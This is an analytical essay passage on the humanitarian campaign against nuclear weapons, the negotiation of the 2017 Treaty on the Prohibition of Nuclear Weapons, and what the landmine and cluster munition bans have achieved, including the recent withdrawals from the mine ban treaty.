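The risk of an accident is hard to estimate from near misses. Seven decades without another nuclear attack could mean that the safeguards work or that everyone has been lucky, and a list of incidents cannot show which. Austria's chair tried to avoid this problem by arguing that even a low probability is unacceptable when the consequences are so great. A defender of deterrence would answer that nuclear weapons may also have prevented major wars and that the deaths avoided should be counted, though their number is at least as uncertain as the risk of an accident.

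### Survivors

Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had a session to themselves at Nayarit. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived Hiroshima as a schoolgirl, gave an opening statement in Vienna. Austria also invited people whom nuclear tests had harmed in Australia, the Marshall Islands and Utah. Their presence showed that nuclear weapons had hurt people in peacetime too, including citizens of the country testing them.

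Survivors of the atomic bombings could describe injuries that diplomats usually saw as statistics, and show how long those injuries lasted. The ICRC reported that Red Cross hospitals in Hiroshima and Nagasaki treated nearly 12,000 officially recognised survivors in the year to March 2015. Campaigners against superintelligence have no comparable witnesses.

The American delegation responded to this part of the programme in its statement, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces. The delegation acknowledged that radioactive particles from American tests had "found their way into our children", then said that the United States opposed a ban, a nuclear weapons convention and any fixed timetable for elimination. Someone can believe everything a survivor says and still think that deterrence is the best way to prevent another Hiroshima. Testimony is good evidence of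 what the weapons do, but it cannot establish whether keeping them makes their use more or less likely.

### Who had the right to speak

If fallout and famine cross borders, every government has a reason to care what happens to nuclear weapons, whether or not it owns any. In discussions of deterrence, the states with nuclear weapons were the natural authorities because they had the war plans, secret intelligence and strategists. A government in Costa Rica or Ghana had little to contribute and, on one view, little at stake. Discussing humanitarian effects also required different expertise. At Oslo, the specialists included the UN refugee agency and the World Food Programme, which knew about burns, displaced people and food shipments, and could say with some authority that they would not be able to cope.

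The conferences also bypassed the usual forum for negotiating arms treaties, the UN-linked Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Its 65 members decide everything by consensus, and by 2015 it had not negotiated anything for almost twenty years. Nobody needed permission from the nuclear-armed states to hold a conference in Mexico. In *Banning Nuclear Weapons*, Johnson (2014) wanted the next steps to be "open to all and blockable by none".

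Minor says the humanitarian argument also shifts the burden of proof to states that rely on nuclear weapons, which now have to show that doing so is legitimate. The five nuclear-weapon states did not accept this. At the 2015 NPT review, they replied that they had developed deterrence in full knowledge of what the weapons do, and that they had learned nothing new from the conferences. In the UK government's *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), the British ambassador had already agreed that the consequences could be devastating.

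Their reply has some force, since deterrence works by threatening these horrors. Kmentt thinks the new findings undermine it anyway. If even a limited nuclear war would devastate the country that started it, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide, and a rational opponent should not believe it. If leaders make the threat believable by keeping weapons ready to fire, they raise the risk of an accident. The point about accidents seems to me the stronger one, because a threat does not have to be certain to deter. An enemy may hold back because of a small chance that a leader would act irrationally, though Kmentt is frightened by that same chance.

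### Two theories of how campaigns change norms

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink describe transnational advocacy networks, in which activists, researchers, foundations and sometimes officials in different countries work together because they share values. These networks have little power of their own, so they publicise information, use symbols and stories, persuade stronger actors to apply pressure, and hold governments to promises they have already made. Groups whose government ignores them can seek allies abroad to put pressure on it from outside, which Keck and Sikkink call the boomerang pattern. They think campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and when a short chain of causes links that harm to someone responsible.

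Much of this fits the nuclear case. The campaigners could point to bodily harm, to survivors, and to a 2010 statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had accepted. But they lacked leverage, because neither Austria nor Mexico could threaten the United States or Russia with anything that would make them disarm. Pressure from such governments therefore had little effect.

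Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. First, committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. After a tipping point, other governments follow in a cascade, largely because they want to belong and be respected. Finally, people come to take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, but they add that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. They call these critical states. In the landmine campaign, for example, the support of France and Britain mattered because both had produced mines.

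The joint statements followed the first part of this pattern closely. Support grew from 34 states in October 2012 to 80 in April 2013, passing a third of the UN's members (about 65), and reached 125 within another six months. Kmentt compares this growth to a snowball. But no nuclear-armed state signed. Signing also committed states to little. Denmark, Iceland, Japan and Norway, all umbrella states, supported the 2015 statement that nuclear weapons must never be used again under any circumstances, but they have stayed out of the ban treaty.

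### Did the framing cause the treaty?

Campaigners soon claimed that the Oslo conference had changed the debate. Fihn and Acheson (2013), in *Moving towards a ban on nuclear weapons*, call it "instrumental in reframing the discourse". Krasno and Szeli (2021), in *Banning the Bomb*, develop the claim at length. As constructivists, they think that states' interests depend partly on how leaders see themselves and one another, so a new idea can change those interests. They credit the treaty to the humanitarian argument and to close cooperation between campaigners and governments.

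Krasno and Szeli conclude that presenting the bomb as a moral issue had a profound effect on support for it. Part of their evidence is a 1991 survey of sixty Brazilian officials, officers, business leaders and nuclear scientists, in which those who thought moral considerations should guide leaders tended to oppose a Brazilian bomb. The survey cannot show that the presentation affected support, because nobody changed how the issue was presented and then measured the result. People who already opposed the bomb may have been more inclined to call it a moral question.

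In a more sceptical 2018 article in *Global Change, Peace & Security*, Borrie, Spies and Wan, who worked for UN disarmament bodies, asked how far the attempt to change how states framed nuclear weapons contributed to the treaty. They found limits to the usual model, in which a network of activists produces a norm. In their notes, they describe how much governments did at the start. Switzerland paid for a 2010 study that questioned deterrence, and Switzerland and Norway jointly funded a 2011 workshop on humanitarian approaches to abolition. That September, a Norwegian think tank brought experts together in the English village of Amersham, and several of them later helped bring about the conferences. Borrie attended some of these meetings, so the account is partly first-hand.

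The dates also support this account. In August 2010, three months after the NPT review adopted the Swiss phrase, ICAN's leaders were still writing a two-year strategy for a nuclear weapons convention. Doctors had been making the humanitarian argument for decades, so ICAN was not late to it, but campaigners could not have brought 127 governments to Oslo on their own.

The other rival explanation, which Högsta also raised, is frustration with stalled disarmament. Kmentt worked on the conferences and has good reason to credit them, yet he says the initiative gained strength partly because other states had stopped trusting the promises that the five nuclear-weapon states made in 2010. The pattern of support for a ban is consistent with his account. *Nuclear States Face Barrage of Criticism in Vienna* (Global Issues, 2014) reports that only 44 of the 158 states at Vienna backed a ban treaty, after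 nearly two years of humanitarian evidence. Then, during four weeks of failing negotiations at the 2015 NPT review, the number of states supporting Austria's pledge rose from 70 to 109. Those weeks produced much new evidence that the five would not move, but little about burns or famine. However, Austria was also lobbying hard at the time, and some governments may just have been slow to sign.

Neither the humanitarian framing nor frustration with stalled disarmament talks is enough to explain the ban by itself. The ICRC had made the humanitarian case in 1945 without getting a ban, and the Conference on Disarmament had been deadlocked since the 1990s without prompting states to write a treaty elsewhere. I think frustration explains much of the timing, and the framing explains why so many states could meet. Governments that would have refused to negotiate a ban found it awkward to refuse an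 invitation to hear about burn victims. A few hosts then decided how far to push. This is a judgement from public documents, and the files of governments that changed their position would be better evidence. Potter found surprisingly little scholarship on the subject and called for more work on how officials and campaigners dealt with each other.

Norway's record is the strongest evidence against the idea that the humanitarian argument was enough to persuade governments. Norway hosted the first conference and signed the joint statements from the beginning. In 2015, after a change of government, it declined to co-sponsor a paper that would have turned the conferences' findings into NPT commitments, although neither the evidence nor its membership in NATO had changed.

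## How the treaty was negotiated without the nuclear-armed states

At the Vienna conference of December 2014, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but not nuclear ones, although some umbrella states denied that there was a gap. ICAN helped to gather support for what was later called the Humanitarian Pledge, and 127 states eventually backed it, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *ICAN's mission*. The pledge did not commit them to a particular treaty, and it took another two and a half years and a series of votes before a text was adopted.

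| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | UN General Assembly sets up a working group | 138 | 12 | 34 |
| 19 August 2016 | Working group amends its report to recommend negotiations | 62 | 27 | 8 |
| 19 August 2016 | Working group adopts the amended report | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| 27 October 2016 | General Assembly's First Committee approves a negotiating conference | 123 | 38 | 16 |
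| 7 July 2017 | The conference adopts the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

The working group's tallies come from *Taking Forward Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* (2016), a paper by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The other tallies are in Egeland's doctoral thesis, *The Road to Prohibition* (2017).

### Leaving the consensus rule

The NPT's review conferences decide by consensus, so the whole final draft failed when the United States, Britain and Canada rejected it on the last night of the 2015 conference. They objected that it authorised a meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction whether or not every state in the region agreed. Israel also objected, but it could not block the draft because it had never joined the NPT. Egeland was told in interviews with diplomats and campaigners that several other governments had statements ready to block the same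 text because its passages on disarmament were too weak. Some ban supporters had privately hoped the conference would fail, since that would give them a reason to pursue a ban outside the NPT.

The earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had shown how to do this. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who also work by consensus, tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to Ottawa and challenged them to sign a ban by the end of the following year. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, but it had no veto. It did not get the exceptions and did not sign. Norway followed the same course with cluster munitions after the convention's members failed to agree to start negotiations in November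 2006, and governments adopted that ban in Dublin eighteen months later. Both sets of talks took place outside the UN.

Supporters of a nuclear ban stayed within the UN but took the issue to the General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto. The resolution on negotiations put the conference under the Assembly's rules of procedure "unless otherwise agreed by the conference" (excerpted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT*, 2016). Under those rules, a two-thirds majority is enough even for important questions. According to Ruff, the TPNW is the first nuclear disarmament treaty negotiated through the Assembly.

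This choice of forum made the treaty possible, because under a consensus rule any one of the 38 states that voted against negotiations in October 2016 could have blocked them. The Assembly also had an advantage over the Ottawa and Oslo model. It invited every UN member, so the nuclear-armed states could not say they had been excluded. They argued instead that a process was inclusive only if it worked by consensus. A consensus rule would have protected their interests, but it would also have let them prevent other states from negotiating.

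### The working group of 2016

Austria and Mexico led the proposal for a working group, which met in Geneva for fifteen days between February and August 2016, chaired by Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Their allies attended and had to defend nuclear deterrence without them, while insisting that they too wanted disarmament. Mexico's ambassador called holding both positions "quite frankly insulting".

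Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean states proposed negotiations on a ban, and a group of ten from several regions wanted a conference in 2017. Another 21 states, which called themselves "progressives", wanted to take smaller measures first, such as bringing the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty into force and ending the production of material for bombs, and to leave a general prohibition until last. UNIDIR pointed out that both camps accepted the need for a prohibition at some point. They disagreed about whether it should come before, during or after the elimination of the weapons.

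By the last day, the chair had a draft that most delegations thought they had agreed. Governments had negotiated it in ever smaller meetings closed to campaigners, and supporters of a ban had made a concession. Acheson (2016), in *OEWG recommends the General Assembly ban nuclear weapons in 2017*, reports that the draft now recorded "widespread support" for negotiations instead of the "majority support" in earlier versions. Australia, speaking for fourteen states, still could not accept it and called for a vote. A spokesman later called this "the most effective way to register our opposition", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations*.

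Australia's move to force a vote backfired, because the majority no longer had any reason to keep the compromise wording. Guatemala proposed an amendment recommending a 2017 conference outright, and it passed easily. The progressives had insisted on consensus from the start, and when they abandoned it they ended up with a text further from their position than the one they had rejected.

ICAN counted 107 states that supported negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *107 states indicate support for negotiation of a treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2016). The count exceeds the 103 states that took part in the vote on the report because ICAN also included what governments had said during the meetings. The 68 votes in favour are the firmer figure but understate the support, as the First Committee showed two months later.

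### Pressure on allies

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa formed the core group that brought the resolution to the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly. Another 51 states eventually co-sponsored it. Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference, had by then returned to the NATO position.

On 17 October, ten days before the vote, the United States sent its NATO allies an unofficial memorandum asking them to vote no, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away from any negotiations that followed. It warned that attempts to ban nuclear weapons or to delegitimise deterrence were "fundamentally at odds" with NATO's basic policies. France wrote to its members of the European Parliament asking them to oppose a resolution in support of the talks. ICAN (2016) published both documents and argued that the memorandum undercut the US claim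 that a ban without the nuclear-armed states would be meaningless.

A Russian official said publicly that a hasty ban would be "catastrophic" and would "thrust the world into chaos and instability" (Reif, 2016, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*). Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against the resolution. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour.

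Every NATO member except the Netherlands voted no, which suggests that the pressure worked, but most of them would probably have voted no anyway, since they had opposed a ban in Geneva before the memorandum existed. The pressure had no visible effect on Sweden, which voted yes even though it was cooperating more closely with NATO, which it had not yet joined. The full General Assembly approved the conference on 23 December.

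None of the nine nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, took part in the negotiations. On the opening day, 27 March 2017, US ambassador to the UN Nikki Haley stood outside the hall with allied diplomats and told reporters that a ban was a bad idea while "bad actors" were still misbehaving.

### Four weeks in New York

The first session lasted five days, and the second ran from 15 June to 7 July. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, presided over the negotiations. World Politics Review's *Why the New Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is So Polarizing* reports that the core group had decided it needed a result in 2017 to keep its momentum, and that some experts called the outcome a "shotgun treaty".

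The talks went quickly largely because the strongest opponents were absent. Egeland, who attended, writes that there was not much to negotiate and that delegations mostly proposed additions. Kazakhstan and several Pacific island states, where other countries had tested nuclear weapons, wanted the treaty to recognise the victims of those tests, and the preamble does. Negotiators disagreed about whether a nuclear-armed state should have to disarm before joining, or could join first and disarm under supervision. They settled this by allowing both.

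The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations. Egeland credits PAX and other campaign groups with spurring the lower house of the Dutch parliament to instruct the government to attend. Chatham House (2021) adds that the Dutch were about to chair an NPT meeting and needed to follow other disarmament talks. On the last day, the Dutch delegation called for a vote and was the only one to vote against the treaty. It said the text was incompatible with the country's duties to NATO, had inadequate provisions on verification and undermined the NPT.

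Singapore abstained, partly over a clause on how the treaty relates to earlier agreements. The International Peace Bureau's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) lists 137 states, of which another 13 did not vote. The near-unanimous result is a poor measure of world opinion because most of the states that had voted no in October were absent.

### Threats, assistance and alliances

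Some of the treaty's prohibitions are easy to apply. No party may let another state station nuclear weapons on its territory, so Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey could not join and keep the American bombs they host. But the words "threaten" and "assist" in Article 1 are much harder to interpret.

The treaty bans threatening to use nuclear weapons, and its supporters tend to think this covers deterrence, since deterrence only works if an enemy believes the weapons might be used. Chatham House concludes that a policy of deterrence alone is probably too vague to count as a threat in international law, which usually requires something more specific.

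For umbrella states, the ban on assistance matters more. Parties may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, and a government that asks an ally to keep nuclear weapons ready for its defence may well be encouraging that ally to possess them. A Harvard study cited by Chatham House found that a party would have to leave the nuclear umbrella but could stay in the alliance. Before the negotiations, PAX's *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) had similarly told governments that a ban need not end their part in joint military operations. This may be right in law, but, as Chatham House notes, NATO works by political agreement, and its other members could create difficulties for an ally that joined the treaty, including on matters unrelated to nuclear weapons.

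In *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons* (Just Security, 2017), ICAN members write that the treaty's ban on assistance would also cover financing the production of nuclear weapons. The treaty does not mention financing, so each party has to decide whether the ban covers it.

### What the negotiators left for later

The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* gives little detail on how to check that a country has disarmed. The parties were to choose an authority later, which would negotiate a nuclear-armed state's plan for destroying its weapons and submit it to the other parties for approval. The treaty does not describe what the inspectors could see. If a nuclear-armed state joined before the parties had chosen an authority, the UN Secretary-General would have to call an extraordinary meeting. The state would be expected to pay for its own inspections and dismantling.

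Chatham House calls these arrangements "clearly underdeveloped". It also sees a risk of confusion if the parties choose a new body, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects nuclear material in most countries and would be involved in any dismantling.

The rules for states without nuclear weapons are more definite, but less strict than some governments wanted. Each state must keep whatever IAEA inspection agreements it has when the treaty takes effect for it, and a state without a comprehensive agreement must conclude one. Neither the treaty nor the NPT requires the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to look for secret activities. Countries such as Brazil and Egypt had long refused to accept more inspections while the nuclear-armed states kept their arsenals, so insisting on the protocol could have lost the treaty some supporters.

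Negotiators accepted the gap on disarmament for several reasons. In practical terms, they would have had to guess at the details of any inspection system without the nuclear-armed states taking part, and those states could later have rejected it. Brazil's ambassador had told the First Committee that the ban would be "part of a gradual process", with elimination and verification to follow, and the treaty lets its parties add protocols on both.

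The gap also reflected the treaty's purpose. Mukhatzhanova (2017), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, writes that the negotiators did not expect quick reductions and wanted to make it harder for states to keep relying on nuclear weapons. ICAN's campaigners wrote more bluntly in their Just Security article that they had wanted a treaty that "casts as pariahs" those who keep and defend the weapons, more than an instrument of surveillance. For this purpose, a clear prohibition mattered more than a good inspection system. But the gap left the treaty open to easy criticism, including from the Dutch.

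### The objections of 2016 and 2017

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thought the campaigners were trying to skip necessary stages. In Arms Control Wonk's *Bombs, Bans, and Norms* (2016), he compares their project with the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war and had failed within three years. He considered chemical weapons a better model. Governments banned their use in 1925, though many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The main armies of the Second World War kept to this limited ban against each other, and governments also banned possession some seven decades after 1925. Krepon wanted to begin by strengthening the existing norms against using and testing nuclear weapons, and doubted that any norm could take hold if every nuclear-armed state rejected it.

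Supporters of the ban replied that the step-by-step approach had stalled. The test ban treaty had not entered into force after twenty years, and the Conference on Disarmament had not started negotiating an end to the production of bomb material. Brazil also presented the ban as a stage in its own right. These replies address the charge of impatience but not all of Krepon's argument. The 1925 agreement was narrow and included states with chemical weapons, whereas the TPNW is sweeping and its members have no nuclear weapons. The history of chemical weapons therefore offers little evidence that a norm can begin among states without a weapon and then spread to those that have it.

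Nearly all of the ban's opponents argued that it would split the NPT. Russia said it would "undermine and erode" the older treaty. Lawyers pointed to Article 18 of the TPNW, which leaves a party's obligations under other agreements intact "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Critics took this to mean that the TPNW would override any agreement that conflicted with it. Chatham House thinks NATO's deeper worry was that a government might join the ban, take political credit for opposing nuclear weapons, and decide it could do without the NPT and its inspections.

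A Swiss government report in 2018 found no legal conflict between the TPNW and the NPT. The TPNW's preamble calls the NPT the "cornerstone" of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and achieve disarmament, and parties must keep the inspection agreements they already have. Brazil's ambassador argued that states would be "doubling up" on their promise never to acquire the weapons. UNIDIR thought the claim that a ban would be divisive confused cause and effect, because governments had turned to a ban after the nuclear-armed states failed to keep earlier promises. The 2015 NPT review supports this view, since it collapsed over the Middle East before anyone had agreed to negotiate a ban. A ban could still do further damage if it gave a state that wanted to leave the NPT another treaty to point to, and nobody in 2017 could know whether any state would use it that way.

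Australia's ambassador objected that a ban "would not rid us of one nuclear weapon". Three days earlier, Austria had argued that no comparable treaty had begun with every state taking part, and that a ban would lay the foundation for a later system of elimination. Ritchie and Egeland (2018) go further in *The Diplomacy of Resistance*. They argue that the nuclear-armed states' near-certain refusal to sign was "precisely the point", because the treaty was meant to record everyone else's rejection of the existing order.

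The American memorandum of October 2016, which concerned the treaty's effect on NATO and its allies, helps to show what a treaty negotiated without the nuclear-armed states might do. ICAN was right that Washington would hardly have lobbied so hard against the treaty if it thought it would have no effect. The memorandum is good evidence that American officials feared losing political support for deterrence in places like the Netherlands, but it doesn't show that they expected to give up weapons.

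Any such pressure would also be uneven. Chatham House reports frustration within NATO that campaigners seemed to focus mostly on Western democracies. The treaty's rules are the same for every country, but a Russian campaigner has much less chance of influencing the government than a Dutch one, who can lobby parliament. The campaigners had no complete answer to the risk that only the democracies would respond. That could result in one-sided disarmament, which NATO said its adversaries would not reward.

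### What governments did and what campaigners did

Governments took all the formal steps. Austria wrote the pledge, a Thai diplomat chaired the working group, Guatemala proposed the amendment, the core group of six introduced the resolution, and Costa Rica's ambassador presided over the final talks. Only states could vote, and they could also exclude campaigners from talks, as they did in Geneva in August 2016.

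Campaigners did much of the work between these steps. ICAN's members say they cold-called politicians, pitched stories to journalists, and checked which countries were due to speak next so they could give them talking points. They arranged for survivors to address the 2017 conference, including Setsuko Thurlow from Hiroshima and Sue Coleman, who grew up near a British test site in South Australia. They also helped persuade the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, to accept a simple ban as an interim step towards the comprehensive convention it had long preferred. Ritchie and Egeland consider this change important to the process. Without it, many of the 122 votes might have gone to a different proposal.

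Whether a government had a nuclear-armed ally predicted its position on the negotiations. Australia and Norway both opposed the talks, although ICAN has dozens of partners in the two countries. Egeland found that support for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions was a poor guide to who would support this one. This voting pattern does not fit well with the claim by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, an ICAN partner, that governments and observers widely acknowledge ICAN's lobbying as "the key factor" in the success of the negotiations. Diplomats from states without nuclear-armed allies told Egeland that they were angry about broken promises under the NPT, and one said that "we just got fed up". Lobbying did not create this anger, but it may have turned it into votes for a particular treaty.

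The two sides' contributions are also hard to separate. Ritchie and Egeland trace the humanitarian initiative to informal lunches in 2009 and 2010 among people who had worked together on the cluster munitions ban, some of them officials. Norway then paid for research and for campaign groups, including ICAN. Egeland worked from 2013 to 2016 at an Oslo institute that also received Norwegian money for this work, and so knew many of the people involved. These connections make the account more detailed, but they also mean it is not fully independent.

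The Netherlands offers the clearest evidence of what campaigners could do on their own. They helped win a parliamentary majority that sent an unwilling government to the negotiations against the explicit advice of the United States, but they could not make the government vote for the treaty.

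## What the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons have changed

The landmine ban, in force since 1999, has had the longest time to change what governments do. Its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, and some countries outside it have stopped making or exporting them. But five European members have recently left, and casualties are rising. The nuclear ban is harder to judge because none of its members had weapons to destroy. Any effect on arsenals would have to be indirect, through investors, public opinion or how governments justify their policies.

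### Mines destroyed and land cleared

A state that joins the Mine Ban Treaty has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its minefields. By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks to destroy, and both had missed their deadlines by more than fifteen years.

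The treaty has no inspectors, so the campaign set up the Monitor in 1998. Its researchers work mainly from public information, including the reports that governments must file each year. The total is therefore only as accurate as those reports, and a campaign has an interest in showing that its treaty works. Still, the Monitor often publishes unfavorable findings about members, including signs that Ukraine has used and made mines while bound by the ban.

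Clearing land has taken much longer. In 2024 members declared about 1,115 square kilometres safe, some 80 per cent of it on the basis of information alone, without searching the ground. Clearance teams cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). In 2014 the members set a goal of finishing by 2025. Only five have finished since then, and 26 of the 32 that still have deadlines have been clearing mines for twenty years or more.

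The mine ban treaty probably deserves more credit for the destroyed stockpiles than for the cleared fields. MAG, a charity that clears mines, began work in 1989, eight years before governments adopted the ban, and farmers need safe land with or without a treaty. An army has less reason to destroy its own weapons unless a rule requires it, though some of the destroyed mines may have been obsolete anyway.

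### Casualties

Before the ban, mines killed or injured more than 20,000 people a year, according to Steve Goose of the landmine campaign in Simon's *One win against weapons could fuel another* (2018). Common Dreams reports that the Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024. That is roughly 6,400 a year, less than a third of Goose's figure.

The comparison overstates the treaty's effect because Goose's number is an estimate of all casualties, whereas the Monitor counts only recorded ones, and many people die in places where nobody keeps records. The yearly count fell to about 3,500 in 2013, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives at least 6,929 for 2025, the most since 2020 and above the yearly average since the treaty took effect.

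About half of the casualties in 2025 occurred in two countries that never joined the mine ban treaty. Myanmar had 1,891 and Syria 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began publishing in 1999. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half as civilians went home after the fall of the Assad government. Casualties can therefore rise when peace lets people return to mined areas that war had kept them out of.

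The totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs and from improvised mines built by armed groups. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines 1,540. The treaty covers improvised mines that are set off by their victims, but the groups that lay them are not parties to it. The figure for factory-made mines is a better measure of what a treaty between governments can influence, and it had tripled since 2020.

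### States that never joined the mine ban

If the mine ban had created a norm that reached beyond its members, armies outside it should also have changed their conduct, and production records offer some evidence that they did. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines now lists twelve as producers, all of them non-members. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have never promised to stop permanently.

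Singapore is one of the eight. Its only known producer, Singapore Technologies Engineering, said in November 2015 that it no longer designed, made or sold the mines. Norway's government pension fund had refused to hold the company's shares since 2002 because of them. Singapore has still not joined the treaty, so the company had no legal obligation to stop. But its statement came thirteen years after the Norwegian decision, so it is hard to say how much losing the investor mattered.

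Landmine exports almost stopped in the mid-1990s. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines credits its own movement and the stigma that the treaty created, but the treaty came too late to have started the change. The United States halted its exports on 23 October 1992, five years before there was a treaty. Campaigners may still have helped to end the trade, because one of the six organisations that founded the campaign that month, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, had already lobbied Congress on the issue.

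Mine stockpiles outside the treaty are weaker evidence of its effect than they look. In 1999 the campaign's researchers estimated that non-members held about 160 million mines, and they now estimate fewer than 50 million. Most of the difference comes from China. The researchers had guessed that it held 110 million mines, but China later told them that it had fewer than five million. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether it destroyed 100 million mines or never had them.

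In a 2017 book, the political scientist Adam Bower makes the fullest case that the mine ban changed the behaviour of great powers that did not join it. He argues that a treaty without them can still set the standard by which others judge them, and that they adjust their conduct to it. The United States is the best example. It has not used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. In June 2022 the Biden administration used the wording of Article 1 of the treaty when it promised that, outside the Korean peninsula, it would not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits.

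The United States gave up little by its restraint, however, because it fought mostly far from home, with air power and precision weapons, and seldom had a border to defend. It departed from that policy when mines became useful again. On 20 November 2024 the administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. Ukraine had asked for the mines, although as a party to the mine ban treaty it had promised never to acquire them. The transfers went ahead despite concern from at least 29 countries and the European Union.

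Countries with tense borders have been least willing to change. India announced in 2020 that it would make more of its own mines, and at the end of 2021 its army began receiving the first of 700,000 mines of a new type. South Korea is exploring an artillery shell that scatters mines, and plans to begin mass production in 2030 or 2031. To give up mines, both governments would have to believe that they could defend their borders equally well without them, and a norm against mines gives them no reason to believe this.

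### The five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed freedom to choose new weapons. Two weeks later Finland's prime minister announced that Finland also intended to leave. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a member gives notice, unless the member is then in an armed conflict.

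| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Stated plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a stockpile |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a stockpile |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Produce them and acquire a stockpile |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce them |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Produce them |

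These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Poland and Finland intend to make millions of antipersonnel mines, Euronews reports in *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Overton (2026) writes in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress* that Finland alone plans to acquire a million.

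Russia is the obvious cause, since it has mined large parts of Ukraine and all five countries are on or near its borders. But military leaders in three of the five had recently advised that they could manage without mines. Finland's defence forces said in 2022 that they did not see mines as "a critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines did little against mechanised infantry, that more modern weapons were at least as effective, and that watching a minefield day and night would take many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could achieve its military aims within the treaty.

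Three months later Estonia's defence minister recommended leaving the mine ban treaty. Russia's full-scale war had already lasted three years, so the invasion alone cannot explain the timing. The commanders may have changed their minds as they watched minefields slow attacks in Ukraine. The governments may also have trusted American protection less in 2025, or wanted to show voters and Moscow that they were serious about defence. Finland's prime minister said that the country faced no immediate military threat, which suggests that the decision was more about keeping options open than meeting an urgent need. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty and publicly expressed concern about the withdrawals.

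Before they left the treaty, all five states had voted every year for the UN resolution promoting it, and had condemned Russia for using mines in Ukraine. Their support was apparently sincere while they felt safe. The Monitor describes the public reaction of other members as "relatively muted", although the UN Secretary-General, the African Group and at least 22 individual members did object. A norm holds partly because states expect consequences for breaking it, and these five faced very few.

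Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Its draft law cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The campaign answers that the ban applies "under any circumstances" and has no provision for suspension. It is right about the text, since a ban on a weapon of war would achieve little if states could suspend it during a war. Its argument has had no visible effect on Ukraine. Ukrainian groups have posted online about printing parts for 10,000 mines that drones would drop and that have no mechanism to disarm them later.

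The treaty still binds 162 countries, down from 166. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon followed. But the treaty lost more than these numbers suggest. Tonga has no use for landmines, while the five countries that left were among the few members with a heavily armed and hostile neighbour, so their restraint would have mattered most in a war.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie in the ground like mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026), 124 countries have signed or joined the 2008 ban. Members finished destroying their declared stocks at the end of 2023, when Peru completed its share. In total, they destroyed about 1.5 million munitions containing some 179 million small bombs.

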